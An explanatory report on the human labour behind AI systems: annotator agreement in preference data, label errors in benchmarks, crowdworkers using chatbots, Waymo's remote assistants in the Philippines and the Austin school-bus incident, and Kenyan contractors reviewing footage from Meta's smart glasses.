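Random audits are of little use when harmful content is rare. In a sample of prompts from OpenAI's users, Markov and colleagues found self-harm in only 0.04%. For each category, OpenAI's auditors therefore checked ten items that annotators had flagged and ten that the filter had scored as likely to belong there.

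Kappa, like Sama's audit scores for Facebook moderators, measures agreement and not accuracy.

### The annotators behind early chatbots

Developers train a chatbot on human preferences by asking annotators to compare its answers and say which they prefer. They then train another model to predict those choices and use it to adjust the chatbot. OpenAI bought such labels from Scale AI for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). OpenAI's researchers agreed with Scale's annotators 46% of the time on summaries and 38% on the emotional tone of text, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

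OpenAI later hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a freelance marketplace, to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI chose them with a screening test, and they agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A second group, hired from the same suppliers without the test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The test may still have been useful, because it also looked for people who could recognise sensitive content.

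Many of these contractors seem to have worked offshore. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Nationality is only a rough guide to where someone works, and OpenAI did not report agreement by country. But the results show that members of an international team can agree with each other about as often as OpenAI's own researchers, who had agreed 73% of the time when comparing summaries. Seventeen of the 19 respondents said their pay was fair, in contrast to the accounts from Sama.

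Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, relied mostly on American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Its researchers agreed with them about 63% of the time, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). If both answers in a pair were equally likely to be preferred, guessing would produce 50% agreement, so 63% corresponds to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.26, compared with 0.45 for OpenAI's 72.6%.

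These results do not show that Americans are worse annotators, because Anthropic compared its workers with researchers, while OpenAI compared its contractors with each other. Anthropic also let its workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and chose them for the quality of their writing. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data at one stage, so a few individuals could have strongly affected the result.

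A footnote in the Anthropic paper compares workers by location. The researchers tried the general and international workforce on Mechanical Turk and, from spot checks rather than a systematic study, thought the quality "considerably lower". Their American workers also held Amazon's "master" qualification, so the difference could have come from experience instead of location. This is weak evidence that offshore annotators are less accurate, and none of the other studies of preference data described here tests the question directly.

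### Mistakes in standard test sets

Wrong labels also affect the tests that researchers use to compare AI systems. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. Software picked out labels that looked wrong, and five Mechanical Turk workers reviewed each one, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed a sample. If fewer than three of the five accepted the original label, the researchers counted it as an error.

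They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. The rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, which contains doodles. The true rates could be higher, because nobody reviewed the labels the software didn't flag. Not all of the errors were annotators' mistakes, since some datasets took their labels from automated sources.

An error rate of 3% is small for most purposes, but it matters once AI systems make fewer errors than the test labels contain. A system that scores 97% could be better than one that reaches 99% by reproducing wrong labels. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models reproduced such labels more often than smaller ones, though correcting the errors did not change the models' ranking on the two datasets they examined most closely.

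### When annotators honestly disagree

Many of these "errors" had no clear right answer. In ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the reviewers rejected 2,916 labels and agreed on a better one for 1,428 of them. For another 597, they thought both the original label and the software's suggestion were correct, as might happen with a photograph of two objects. For the rest, they either rejected both labels or could not agree.

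Judgements about language leave even more room for honest disagreement. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), a study of hateful, offensive and toxic language, distinguishes clear items, on which almost everyone agrees, from ambiguous ones that divide annotators. An annotator who disagrees with the majority on a clear item has probably made a mistake, but on an ambiguous item may have a different but reasonable view.

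Annotators' backgrounds explain some of these differences. Research reviewed in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) found that annotators in different countries interpreted sarcasm differently, and that crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, differed systematically from experts. Markov and colleagues cite a study in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowdworkers about what counted as hate speech. Where the two groups disagreed and the activists were right, a majority vote among crowdworkers would have removed the correct answer.

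To separate disagreement from error, a company can give annotators the same item again a few weeks later, because someone who changes their answer for no reason was probably careless or unsure. It can also ask them to explain their choices, or check whether disagreement follows language or nationality. If it keeps all the votes instead of only the winning label, it can train a filter on the disagreement too. All of these cost more than marking the minority wrong, but marking them wrong lowers the scores of workers who may understand the text best.

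### Instructions, training, pay and time

There is fairly good evidence that instructions matter. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators who gave a single overall preference between chatbot answers agreed 61.65% of the time. When the researchers asked about helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. The annotators no longer had to weigh helpfulness against risk themselves. OpenAI also held regular meetings to discuss unclear cases and rewrote its filter instructions afterwards. Markov and colleagues say this improved the labels, but they give no figures.

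More recent work shows that the difficulty of the question matters too. For *GENDIS* (2026), annotators labelled 9,600 YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria. In all three countries, they agreed more often on whether a comment was about gender than on whether it was positive, negative or neutral. Agreement also varied between the countries, but because the comments differed too, this does not show that annotators in one country were better.

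Researchers can say much less about training, because they rarely report it. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to examine 2,667 annotation tasks described in research papers from 2018 to 2025. The papers mentioned annotators' training for only 18.7% of the tasks and their language proficiency for 24.0%. Papers that used human judgements to evaluate AI models gave less detail than those that created datasets. Annotators may have had training that a paper did not mention, but readers cannot check whether trained annotators are more accurate without knowing who was trained.

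The evidence on how pay and time limits affect accuracy is weaker still. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya in December 2025. It looked for links between salary, hours, experience, type of employment and exposure to graphic content, but did not measure the accuracy of their work. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated chatbot answers and often disagreed. The researchers suggested that the workers might have lacked knowledge of the subject or spent too little time on the task, but did not test either explanation.

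The time annotators have to read a 1,000-word passage probably affects how accurately they label it. A company could measure the effect by giving annotators the same items and randomly assigning them different time limits or rates of pay.

### Raters for Google and workers on gig platforms

Some of the clearest complaints about deadlines come from the United States. In September 2025 the Guardian interviewed people who rated answers from Google's AI products for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm. Most of the firm's raters on this work were in the United States and earned at least $16 an hour, many times what Sama's workers took home. Those interviewed said the time they had to read, check and rate long answers had been cut from 30 minutes a task to 15. One worried about having had to work on tasks about cancer treatments without any medical knowledge.

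TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that Google had changed the instructions for this work. Previously, GlobalLogic's raters could skip a question if they lacked the expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Under the new instructions, they had to rate the parts they understood and add a note that they did not know the subject. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but help measure how well its systems work.

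That is a reasonable answer for style, and a note about missing expertise is useful if someone acts on it, but it is less reassuring about facts. If raters approve a confident but wrong medical answer, Google's measurements will overstate how well the system works, and its engineers may leave it unfixed.

Scale AI, which runs the gig platform Outlier, has had trouble verifying expertise. In June 2025, Inc. magazine reported on internal documents about Scale's work for Google in 2023 and 2024. According to the documents, contributors to one project meant for experts submitted gibberish, false information and text from chatbots. Scale disputed the story and said it had safeguards to detect and remove spam before customers received any data. Both accounts could be true, because Scale may have removed the bad submissions before delivery.

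Mindrift, a platform owned by the data company Toloka, also advertises for skilled "AI trainers". Journalists analysed thousands of its job postings for a project published by the Pulitzer Center. They concluded that Mindrift recruits far more people than it has work for in order to look large enough to win contracts. If so, a worker may wait weeks for a task and have little chance to improve. A client that sees a long list of experts can't assume they will do its work.

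Many gig workers also have to take whatever work is available. In March 2026 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* described Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan who labelled pornography for eight hours a day and then started a second job, posing as a chatbot to send sexual messages to customers. An algorithm assigned his persona. Asia is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay and mental health care and against strict confidentiality agreements. His account is about harm to workers, but someone working a second shift in a day is also likely to make more mistakes.

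### Annotators who use AI

Annotators who are paid by the task can earn more if they use a chatbot for some of the work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystroke records and an analysis of the text that between 33% and 46% had used a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated about 30%. The estimate fell by about half when the researchers asked workers not to use AI and made copying and pasting harder.

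AI use now seems to depend heavily on the platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave a short survey about drones to 250 Americans in July and August 2025. They found signs of AI use in fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and in more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. All participants had approval rates above 98% on earlier tasks, so a high rate did not rule out AI use.

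The groups had only about 50 people each, and answering a survey is different from labelling data. Xu and Malkin also could not confirm that an answer came from AI. But the gap between the platforms is too large to be due to chance, and every participant lived in the United States, so heavy use of AI is not just an offshore problem.

Preventing workers from using AI can make their work worse. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, AI use fell but the answers got worse. In the 2023 follow-up, workers who were asked not to use AI left more of the essential details out of their summaries. A company that only wants good summaries may be better off with AI-assisted ones.

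If a worker asks a chatbot which of two chatbot answers is better, a company paying for an independent human check does not get one. If three workers ask the same chatbot, a majority vote will mostly count the chatbot's choice three times. The workers will also agree closely with each other, so a high kappa could be a sign of a problem.

Researchers often can't tell when crowdworkers use AI to answer. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones, most often because of their style or because the worker had finished unusually fast. Style is an unreliable clue, and it can't help with labels chosen from a menu. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

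### Expert annotators and labels made by AI

AI models are now good enough at many labelling tasks to replace crowdworkers openly. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated annotation tasks from 14 papers and found that language models agreed with the human annotators more often than 165 American crowdworkers did. In *HumanAgencyBench*, OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.583 for agreement with the average human rating, on a scale similar to kappa. Individual crowdworkers scored 0.320 for agreement with the average of the other crowdworkers.

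Experts are harder to outperform, but they also disagree with each other. For their study of research papers, Kunilovskaya and colleagues had 12 academics, two of them professors, label papers from their own field. The academics gave the same answer 79.2% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matched their agreed final answers 79.9% of the time. The academics disagreed mostly about details that the papers described vaguely, such as annotators' level of expertise, and labellers with more expertise would still have lacked the missing information.

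The academics' work on 72 tasks cost about €6,300 in staff time, or €88 a task. Gemini then labelled 2,667 tasks for €8,300, or about €3 each. The academics' figure includes long discussions to settle disagreements, so it is not the price of a single label. Even so, few companies would pay people to label everything at that price.

People therefore label fewer items, but each label matters more. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used 72 human-labelled tasks to decide whether they could trust Gemini with 2,667. One mislabelled item in a large training set does little damage, but a mistake in a small test set can lead a company to choose the wrong model, which will then repeat its own mistakes across the whole dataset.

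The evidence that AI can take over labelling is also strongest for English text and American crowdworkers. It does not show that a model would do better than an Amharic speaker in Nairobi at recognising a new insult. If companies stop hiring such people because models do well on average, they will have fewer people who could notice the models' mistakes.

Some systems can now work without a large set of labelled examples. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tests an approach in which a model reads the written moderation policy, chooses a category for a post and rates its own confidence. A company can change a sentence of the policy and run the same post again to see whether the decision changes. This makes some mistakes easier to trace than those of a filter like OpenAI's. If the policy's wording caused the mistake, whoever wrote the policy is responsible, not an annotator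 in Kenya.

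## Waymo's remote assistants in the Philippines

A remote assistant, unlike an annotator, answers questions about a car while it is on the road. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs about 3,000 robotaxis in American cities, and some of its remote assistants work in the Philippines. The company told the US Senate about these workers in February 2026. Three weeks earlier, one of its cars had passed a stopped school bus because an assistant in Michigan gave a wrong answer.

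### How a robotaxi asks for help

Waymo's remote assistants respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them for trouble. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), a car's software sends a request when it encounters something ambiguous, sometimes even when it could continue safely without help. The request goes to an available assistant trained for that type of question, who sends back an answer or a suggested path, usually within seconds. The assistant then returns to a shared pool, and their next request may come from a car in another city.

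Some requests are simple checks of whether a passenger has left the car or whether the car needs cleaning. Others are for help finding a way around an obstacle. The software keeps driving while it waits for a reply, and Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone responds.

Zoox, a rival robotaxi company, describes more fully what an assistant sees. Its staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, as well as see the software's planned next move. They can then describe the scene to the software or suggest a path.

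The software can reject an assistant's suggestion. In a video Waymo published in 2024, an assistant proposes a route, but the car waits because a cyclist is about to cross. When the road clears, the car backs up to make space, the assistant again suggests merging, and the car merges.

Waymo says that nobody drives its cars remotely. The closest it comes to remote driving is a tool for moving a car that has stopped beside the hard shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained assistant in the United States can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph until it is out of the lane. Waymo had never used the tool outside training when it wrote to Markey.

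### The people on duty

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time. With a fleet of 3,000, that is one assistant for every 43 cars. The number of moving cars per assistant is lower, because some of the fleet is always parked or charging. But the 70 include a team that deals with collisions, so fewer than 70 people answer ordinary questions.

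About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in two cities in the Philippines, and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Waymo reserves the most complex work for its Event Response Team, which is entirely in the United States. The team responds to collisions, talks to police and passengers, collects data for regulators and arranges towing.

Outsourcing firms and Waymo's own managers jointly supervise the Philippine assistants. Applicants need a Philippine driving licence, a clean driving record for at least five years, and upper-intermediate English (B2 on the European scale). They must also pass criminal background checks, drug tests, and tests of colour vision and spatial recognition. Waymo trains recruits in the road rules of the places where its cars drive, and retrains all its assistants every six months. Every three months, 45% of assistants take a random drug and alcohol test.

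Waymo's vetting is much stricter than what Sama's moderators described, but it manages the work in a similar way. Waymo measures assistants on correctness and handling time, and supervisors check a sample of their answers. An assistant who makes a mistake loses their certification at once and must retrain before returning to live requests. Assistants can log out whenever they are tired, and the system passes their work to someone else. It is unclear from the letter how often they can do this before it affects their record.

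Waymo also hired TÜV SÜD, a certification company, to audit its remote assistance in 2025. The auditors spent several days at one of the centres, confirmed that Waymo followed the industry's best-practice guide, and checked that the assistants were advising the cars and not driving them. The audit is useful evidence about training and procedures, but an error rate would be better evidence of how accurate the assistants' answers are.

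Markey did not ask what the assistants earn, so their pay cannot be compared here with that of Sama's moderators. Waymo's example shifts last nine hours. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks and employs all its assistants in the United States, has the longest shifts in these disclosures, at 12 hours (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Its assistants get three or four days off a week and can report fatigue without punishment.

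### The delay from Manila

The median one-way delay for messages between a car and an assistant is 150 milliseconds for Waymo's American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A car at 25 mph travels about 1.7 metres in 150 milliseconds and 2.8 metres in 250.

An extra metre would matter a great deal if someone in Manila were steering, because every correction would arrive late. It matters much less for advice, because the assistant needs several seconds to look and reply, and a car moving at 25 mph would cover 56 metres in five seconds. A stationary car would wait about a fifth of a second longer for an answer from the Philippines than for one from Arizona.

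Waymo and Markey disagree about how much distance contributes to the delay. Waymo says network design matters more, and points out that its two American centres have the same delay despite being over 1,000 miles apart. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, answers that the overseas delay is two-thirds longer. Markey's office is probably right about the cause. Light takes about 60 milliseconds to travel the roughly 12,000 kilometres from the Philippines to the American Southwest through optical fibre, which would account for more than half of the 100-millisecond difference. It takes only about 8 milliseconds to travel 1,000 miles, too little to show up in rounded figures.

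But the report's evidence of danger comes from research on remote driving, which suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can be dangerous. The report acknowledges that nobody has established a dangerous delay for remote assistance.

The worst delays are more concerning than the median ones. Markey asked for worst-case figures, but Waymo gave medians and described its precautions. If the connection fails, the car should find a safe place to stop, but Markey's office objects that this assumes the car can always do so without help.

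### What seven companies told Markey

Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told him that some of Waymo's assistants were in the Philippines. Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, has also raised concerns about them, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

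The replies showed that Waymo was the only one of the seven to use assistants overseas.

| Company | Where assistants work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | United States | Not given |
| May Mobility | United States | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | United States | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | United States | Not given |
| Waymo | United States and the Philippines | 150 ms and 250 ms |
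| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst |

Motional's video takes longer to reach an assistant in the same country than Waymo's takes to reach one in the Philippines, so a company can't guarantee a fast connection just by using domestic assistants. Motional usually has a person in the car too, which reduces the risk.

Tesla's assistants can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph, as well as advise it. The delay therefore matters more for Tesla than for Waymo, but Tesla gave no figure for it.

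All seven companies refused to say how often assistants intervene. Waymo called the number a trade secret and said it was "not material" to judging the software, partly because the software resolves most requests itself. May Mobility said companies count interventions differently, so comparisons could mislead.

The second objection is reasonable, but a common definition would solve the problem. Companies could count only the times an assistant's answer changed what the car did. They could report the number to regulators in confidence if they feared helping competitors.

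Waymo's published figures give only a loose upper limit on the number of requests per ride. Seventy assistants on duty at all times provide 11,760 hours of work a week, during which Waymo gives about 400,000 rides. If each request took 30 seconds and the assistants worked without pause, they could handle about 3.5 requests per ride. The true figure could be one request per ride or one per fifty rides, which would mean very different levels of dependence on people.

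Waymo also withheld information about crashes and near misses in which an assistant's advice played a part. This is a more serious gap, because how often a company's vehicles need help does not show how good that help is. Waymo told Markey that its ratio of assistants to vehicles was confidential, although it published the numbers of both the same day.

Markey argues that reliance on assistants undermines the companies' claims of autonomy. Waymo had publicly explained its remote assistance in 2024, so its conduct differs from concealing human labour from investors. But Waymo's description of its cars as "fully autonomous" is hard to assess without knowing how often the cars get an answer from a person.

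### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, in daylight and clear weather, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to wait. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how a vehicle with an automated driving system passed the bus.

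An empty, oncoming Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. After three other cars had passed, the Waymo car sent an assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind followed it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them apparently driven by people, and none crashed.

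The software was right to stop, and the person checking its decision reversed it. Waiting for the bus to leave would have caused a short delay at worst.

Waymo says its cars can refuse unsafe advice. This ability protects well against unsafe paths but poorly against factual errors, and it did not help with the bus. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. But the software had requested help with the bus because it could not interpret the scene with confidence, so it had little basis for overruling the answer.

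The NTSB has not explained the assistant's mistake. The assistant may have seen other cars driving past and concluded that the bus was not loading, or may have had trouble making out the flashing lights on video. Waymo has been testing with the school district to better understand the buses' lighting, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). That headline overstates the agency's findings, because the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

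Markey asks in his report whether the assistant held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had shown them an outdated picture. The report does not mention that the assistant was in Novi, Michigan, though the NTSB had published the location four weeks earlier. According to the report, only Waymo's overseas assistants lack American licences, so the assistant in Novi presumably had one. A slow connection is also an unlikely cause. The stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so a picture from a fraction of a second earlier would have shown them too.

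The incident is therefore evidence that human review can fail, but it does not show whether American and Philippine assistants differ in accuracy. Waymo could compare them, because it logs every interaction and scores a sample for correctness. It would have to compare their answers to the same type of question, since the hardest tasks go only to Americans. Requests about school buses would be a good place to start.

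### More school buses

Austin's schools had reported more than 20 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses during that school year, according to School Bus Fleet. They had also recorded thousands of violations by other vehicles, the vast majority of them driven by people. The counts alone don't show whether Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers at stopping for school buses, because that depends on how often each group meets a stopped bus.

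Waymo had already tried to fix the problem with a software update. It told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, that it had finished the update on 17 November 2025, and it issued a formal recall the following month. The Austin incident happened eight weeks after the update.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked on 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents, and opening an inquiry is not a finding that the update failed.

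The defect could make cars pass a school bus after slowing down or stopping, as Reuters reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The East Oltorf Street incident fits this pattern, but a software mistake with no assistant involved could also produce it. NHTSA plans to establish the causes of the later incidents. If many of them followed an assistant's wrong answer, Waymo would need to change its questions, its training or how much its cars rely on a single reply, as well as its software.

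Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March. That is encouraging, though schools were closed for part of that time and police do not ticket every violation.

### If the assistant had been in Manila

The NTSB could have learned most of what happened without the assistant's help. Waymo is an American company and a party to the investigation, so investigators can demand the records it controls, wherever the assistant was sitting. Those records include the video, the question, the answer and the time each was sent.

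They would have had more trouble getting testimony. Federal law lets the NTSB summon witnesses from anywhere in the United States, including Novi, but not from Manila. American courts can order US citizens and residents who are abroad to testify, but not a Filipino who lives in the Philippines. The two countries' legal assistance treaty covers only criminal cases. In a civil lawsuit, an American judge could ask a Philippine court to question the witness, which might take months.

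An assistant in Manila would probably have spoken to investigators by video if Waymo had asked the outsourcing firm to arrange it. Waymo would have had good reason to help, because it needs regulators' approval to expand. But the assistant might have left the job by then, or been reluctant to describe pressure from a supervisor while the employer was listening. Investigators who can't compel a private interview are less likely to learn why an assistant pressed "No".

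The outsourcing firm's records could also be harder to get. Waymo has the logs from its software, but the firm may hold the rotas, disciplinary notes and complaints about targets. A subpoena might reach these records if the firm had an American parent company. Otherwise, access could depend on what Waymo's contract requires the firm to hand over. Markey's office also warns that overseas centres may be subject to foreign data-protection laws instead of American ones.

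Waymo would have been responsible for the violation wherever the assistant was, because since 2017 Texas law has treated the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator for the purposes of traffic law. The main difference from the Kenyan lawsuits is that a family in Austin could sue Waymo in the country where the accident happened and the company is based, although an assistant in Manila would be harder to reach as a witness.

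### Licences and locations

Markey's office argues that everyone who advises a car on American roads should generally hold an American licence, because road rules differ between countries. The concern is fair for Waymo's Philippine assistants, who may never have driven near an American school bus. But a licence only roughly tests the knowledge they need. A driver licensed in Michigan has not passed a Texas exam, and the question in Austin was about what the bus was doing rather than what the law required. Testing assistants on recorded scenes from the cities they serve would check the relevant skill more directly, and Waymo says it already trains them with such recordings.

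An early version of California's Senate Bill 1246 would have banned Waymo's use of assistants in the Philippines by requiring remote assistants for commercial driverless vehicles to work in the United States and hold a Californian licence. That version also required one assistant or remote driver for every three robotaxis, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). Waymo has one for every 43 robotaxis. Even its assistants in Michigan would have needed new licences to assist cars in California.

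The bill's supporters said that local knowledge and shorter delays would make the roads safer. They also cited a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 that stalled about 1,500 Waymo cars. Some blocked fire engines and ambulances, and emergency workers who called for help waited on hold for up to 53 minutes. The incident is a strong argument for having more assistants available in an emergency, but it does not show that they have to be in America.

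In June, the bill's location rule still covered remote assistants, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. By the time the bill became law on 30 September, the rule applied only to remote drivers, meaning people who steer, brake or accelerate a vehicle in real time. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), the final version takes effect in July 2028 and requires remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. Companies must also have enough communications capacity for the most remote sessions they might need at once. Waymo can therefore keep using assistants in the Philippines for its Californian cars, as long as the assistants only advise.

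In Congress, the BUILD America 250 Act would require all remote assistants, dispatchers and remote drivers for driverless trucks to be physically in the United States or its territories, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). Aurora's truck assistants already work in Texas and Pennsylvania. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the requirement concerns commercial motor vehicles, so it would probably not affect Waymo's robotaxis.

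Markey asked NHTSA in March to investigate the companies' practices and said he was preparing a bill of his own. The bill would set standards for delays and for assistants' location and qualifications, and require companies to report more (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The reporting rules could be the most useful part, because regulators can't tell whether offshore assistants make more mistakes until companies disclose each centre's error rate.

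Washington, DC, is considering a different approach, a November proposal that would let the city limit remote operators' hours, set the number of vehicles each can support and require them to hold a driving licence (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). Limits on hours and workload would address possible causes of mistakes in both Novi and Manila. Requiring a second assistant to confirm before a car passes what may be a school bus would do the same, though cars would wait somewhat longer.

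As worded in April, the SELF DRIVE Act, Congress's leading bill on driverless vehicles, would override all state and local laws on the subject. If Congress passed it in that form, it could override California's rule on remote drivers before the rule takes effect.

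## Footage from Meta's smart glasses reviewed in Nairobi

Until spring 2026, annotators at Sama in Nairobi reviewed footage from Meta's smart glasses, some of which showed people in their bedrooms and bathrooms. Two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, published the annotators' accounts on 27 February, according to TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta's AI glasses say they see users' most intimate moments*. Naipanoi Lepapa, a freelance journalist based in Kenya, reported the story with Ahmed Abdigadir and Julia Lindblom. Less than two months later, Meta ended its contract with Sama, and Sama gave redundancy notices to 1,108 people.

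### Labelling pictures and checking answers

Meta sells the glasses under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands. They have a camera, microphones and a voice assistant, so a wearer can look at a plant and ask what it is. Sama's annotators labelled and described objects in pictures and videos to train the assistant. The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards* reports that the annotators also read transcripts of conversations and checked whether the assistant had answered correctly. They did this after the wearer had received the answer, so corrections could only improve later answers.

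According to UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses*, reviewers see some of the pictures that the assistant takes to answer a question, but not the ordinary photos and videos that wearers take. They rate how useful or accurate the assistant's answer was. In the United States and Canada, the Live AI feature can also produce video clips.

Annotators told the Swedish newspapers that they had seen people using the toilet, undressing, having sex and watching pornography, as well as bank cards that wearers had filmed by mistake. Some transcripts were about crimes or protests. According to a BBC report on MyJoyOnline, one man's glasses were still recording in a bedroom when a woman, apparently his wife, undressed.

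Daring Fireball's *Low-Wage Contractors in Kenya See What Users See* (2026) quotes an annotator who thought people could not have known about the recordings, because "if they knew they wouldn't be recording". UploadVR attributes such recordings to accidental activation. Since late 2024 the assistant has taken a picture whenever a question seems to need one, so if it wrongly detects "Hey Meta" in ordinary speech, it may take a picture the wearer didn't request.

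Hamburg's data protection regulator tested the first-generation glasses and found that they rarely activated by accident. Only similar-sounding words such as "metamorphosis" set them off, and the glasses generally detected the mistake and stopped recording, according to Rijo (2026), in *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent*. Even rare mistakes could still produce many unwanted pictures, because Meta sold more than seven million pairs in 2025, as The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses see* reports. If one in a thousand of those pairs took one unwanted picture a week, the total would be more than 7,000 a week.

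The bedroom recording sounds more like a video the man started and forgot about. If so, it either came from a Live AI session or was the kind of footage that UploadVR says reviewers never see.

The evidence that annotators saw intimate footage is strong. ChannelNews' *Meta Employees Caught Viewing Intimate Footage Through Smart Glasses* reports that the newspapers interviewed more than 30 Sama employees, and Meta confirmed that contractors sometimes review what people share with its assistant. Nobody has published figures on how common such footage was or how accurately the annotators judged the assistant's answers.

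### Blurred faces and a weak warning light

Former Meta employees told the newspapers that software automatically blurs faces in the material annotators receive, and that Meta is not supposed to use sensitive data for training. Annotators said they could still see some faces. One former Meta employee agreed that the software sometimes misses faces and bodies, especially in difficult light.

The Next Web says the footage was not anonymised. The claim conflicts with the former employees' account of blurring but is partly right, because a voice, a tattoo or a bank card can identify someone whose face is blurred.

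A small light on the frame is supposed to warn bystanders. UploadVR accepts Meta's statement that the light always comes on when the glasses capture an image. But the Hamburg regulator found that bystanders often can't see it, and that on second-generation glasses it stays off when a wearer asks the assistant about their surroundings. These are the recordings that can go to reviewers. Even bystanders who see the light can't know from it that someone in Kenya might watch the recording.

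### What Meta told wearers

Meta advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you", but its terms of service disclosed that it could review people's interactions with its AI and that this review "can be automated or manual". Gioino (2026) reports in *Meta promised it wouldn't spy on you with its AI smart glasses* that these terms made the privacy lawyer Brian Hall unsure whether Meta was legally liable to wearers.

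Accounts differ on whether wearers could refuse to have their footage reviewed. Gioino writes that the review covered people who had opted into sharing data for AI training, and Meta told the BBC that it gets "clear user consent". UploadVR says there is no way to opt out. According to The Decoder, Meta asks for consent before storing voice recordings to improve its products, but people who use the assistant can't stop it from processing their speech, text and images, which Meta may share with third parties. This difference in what users can refuse may explain why the accounts conflict.

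Other companies offer a clearer choice. Apple made human review of Siri recordings opt-in after the Guardian revealed the practice in 2019, and Google lets users of its Gemini assistant opt out of human review.

### Three explanations for the end of the contract

Meta paused its work with Sama in March while it looked into the workers' claims, and then ended the contract. Sama issued the redundancy notices on 16 April, according to HapaKenya. The Next Web reports that the workers got six days' notice. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reports that Sama said it was following Kenya's Employment Act. The act requires a month's notice of redundancy or a month's pay instead.

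Meta says it ended the contract because Sama did not meet its standards, but has not said which standards. Sama says it consistently met Meta's requirements and that nobody had notified it of any failure. Naftali Wambalo of the Africa Tech Workers Movement told the BBC that the standards were "standards of secrecy". He believes Meta wanted to stop workers from talking about human review.

Meta's statement supports part of Wambalo's account, because it links the pause to what the workers had said. But Meta might have discovered a real failure once it started looking. Wambalo had spoken to workers on the glasses project, but he is also suing Meta over Sama's earlier moderation work, and he has published no documents showing Meta's reasons.

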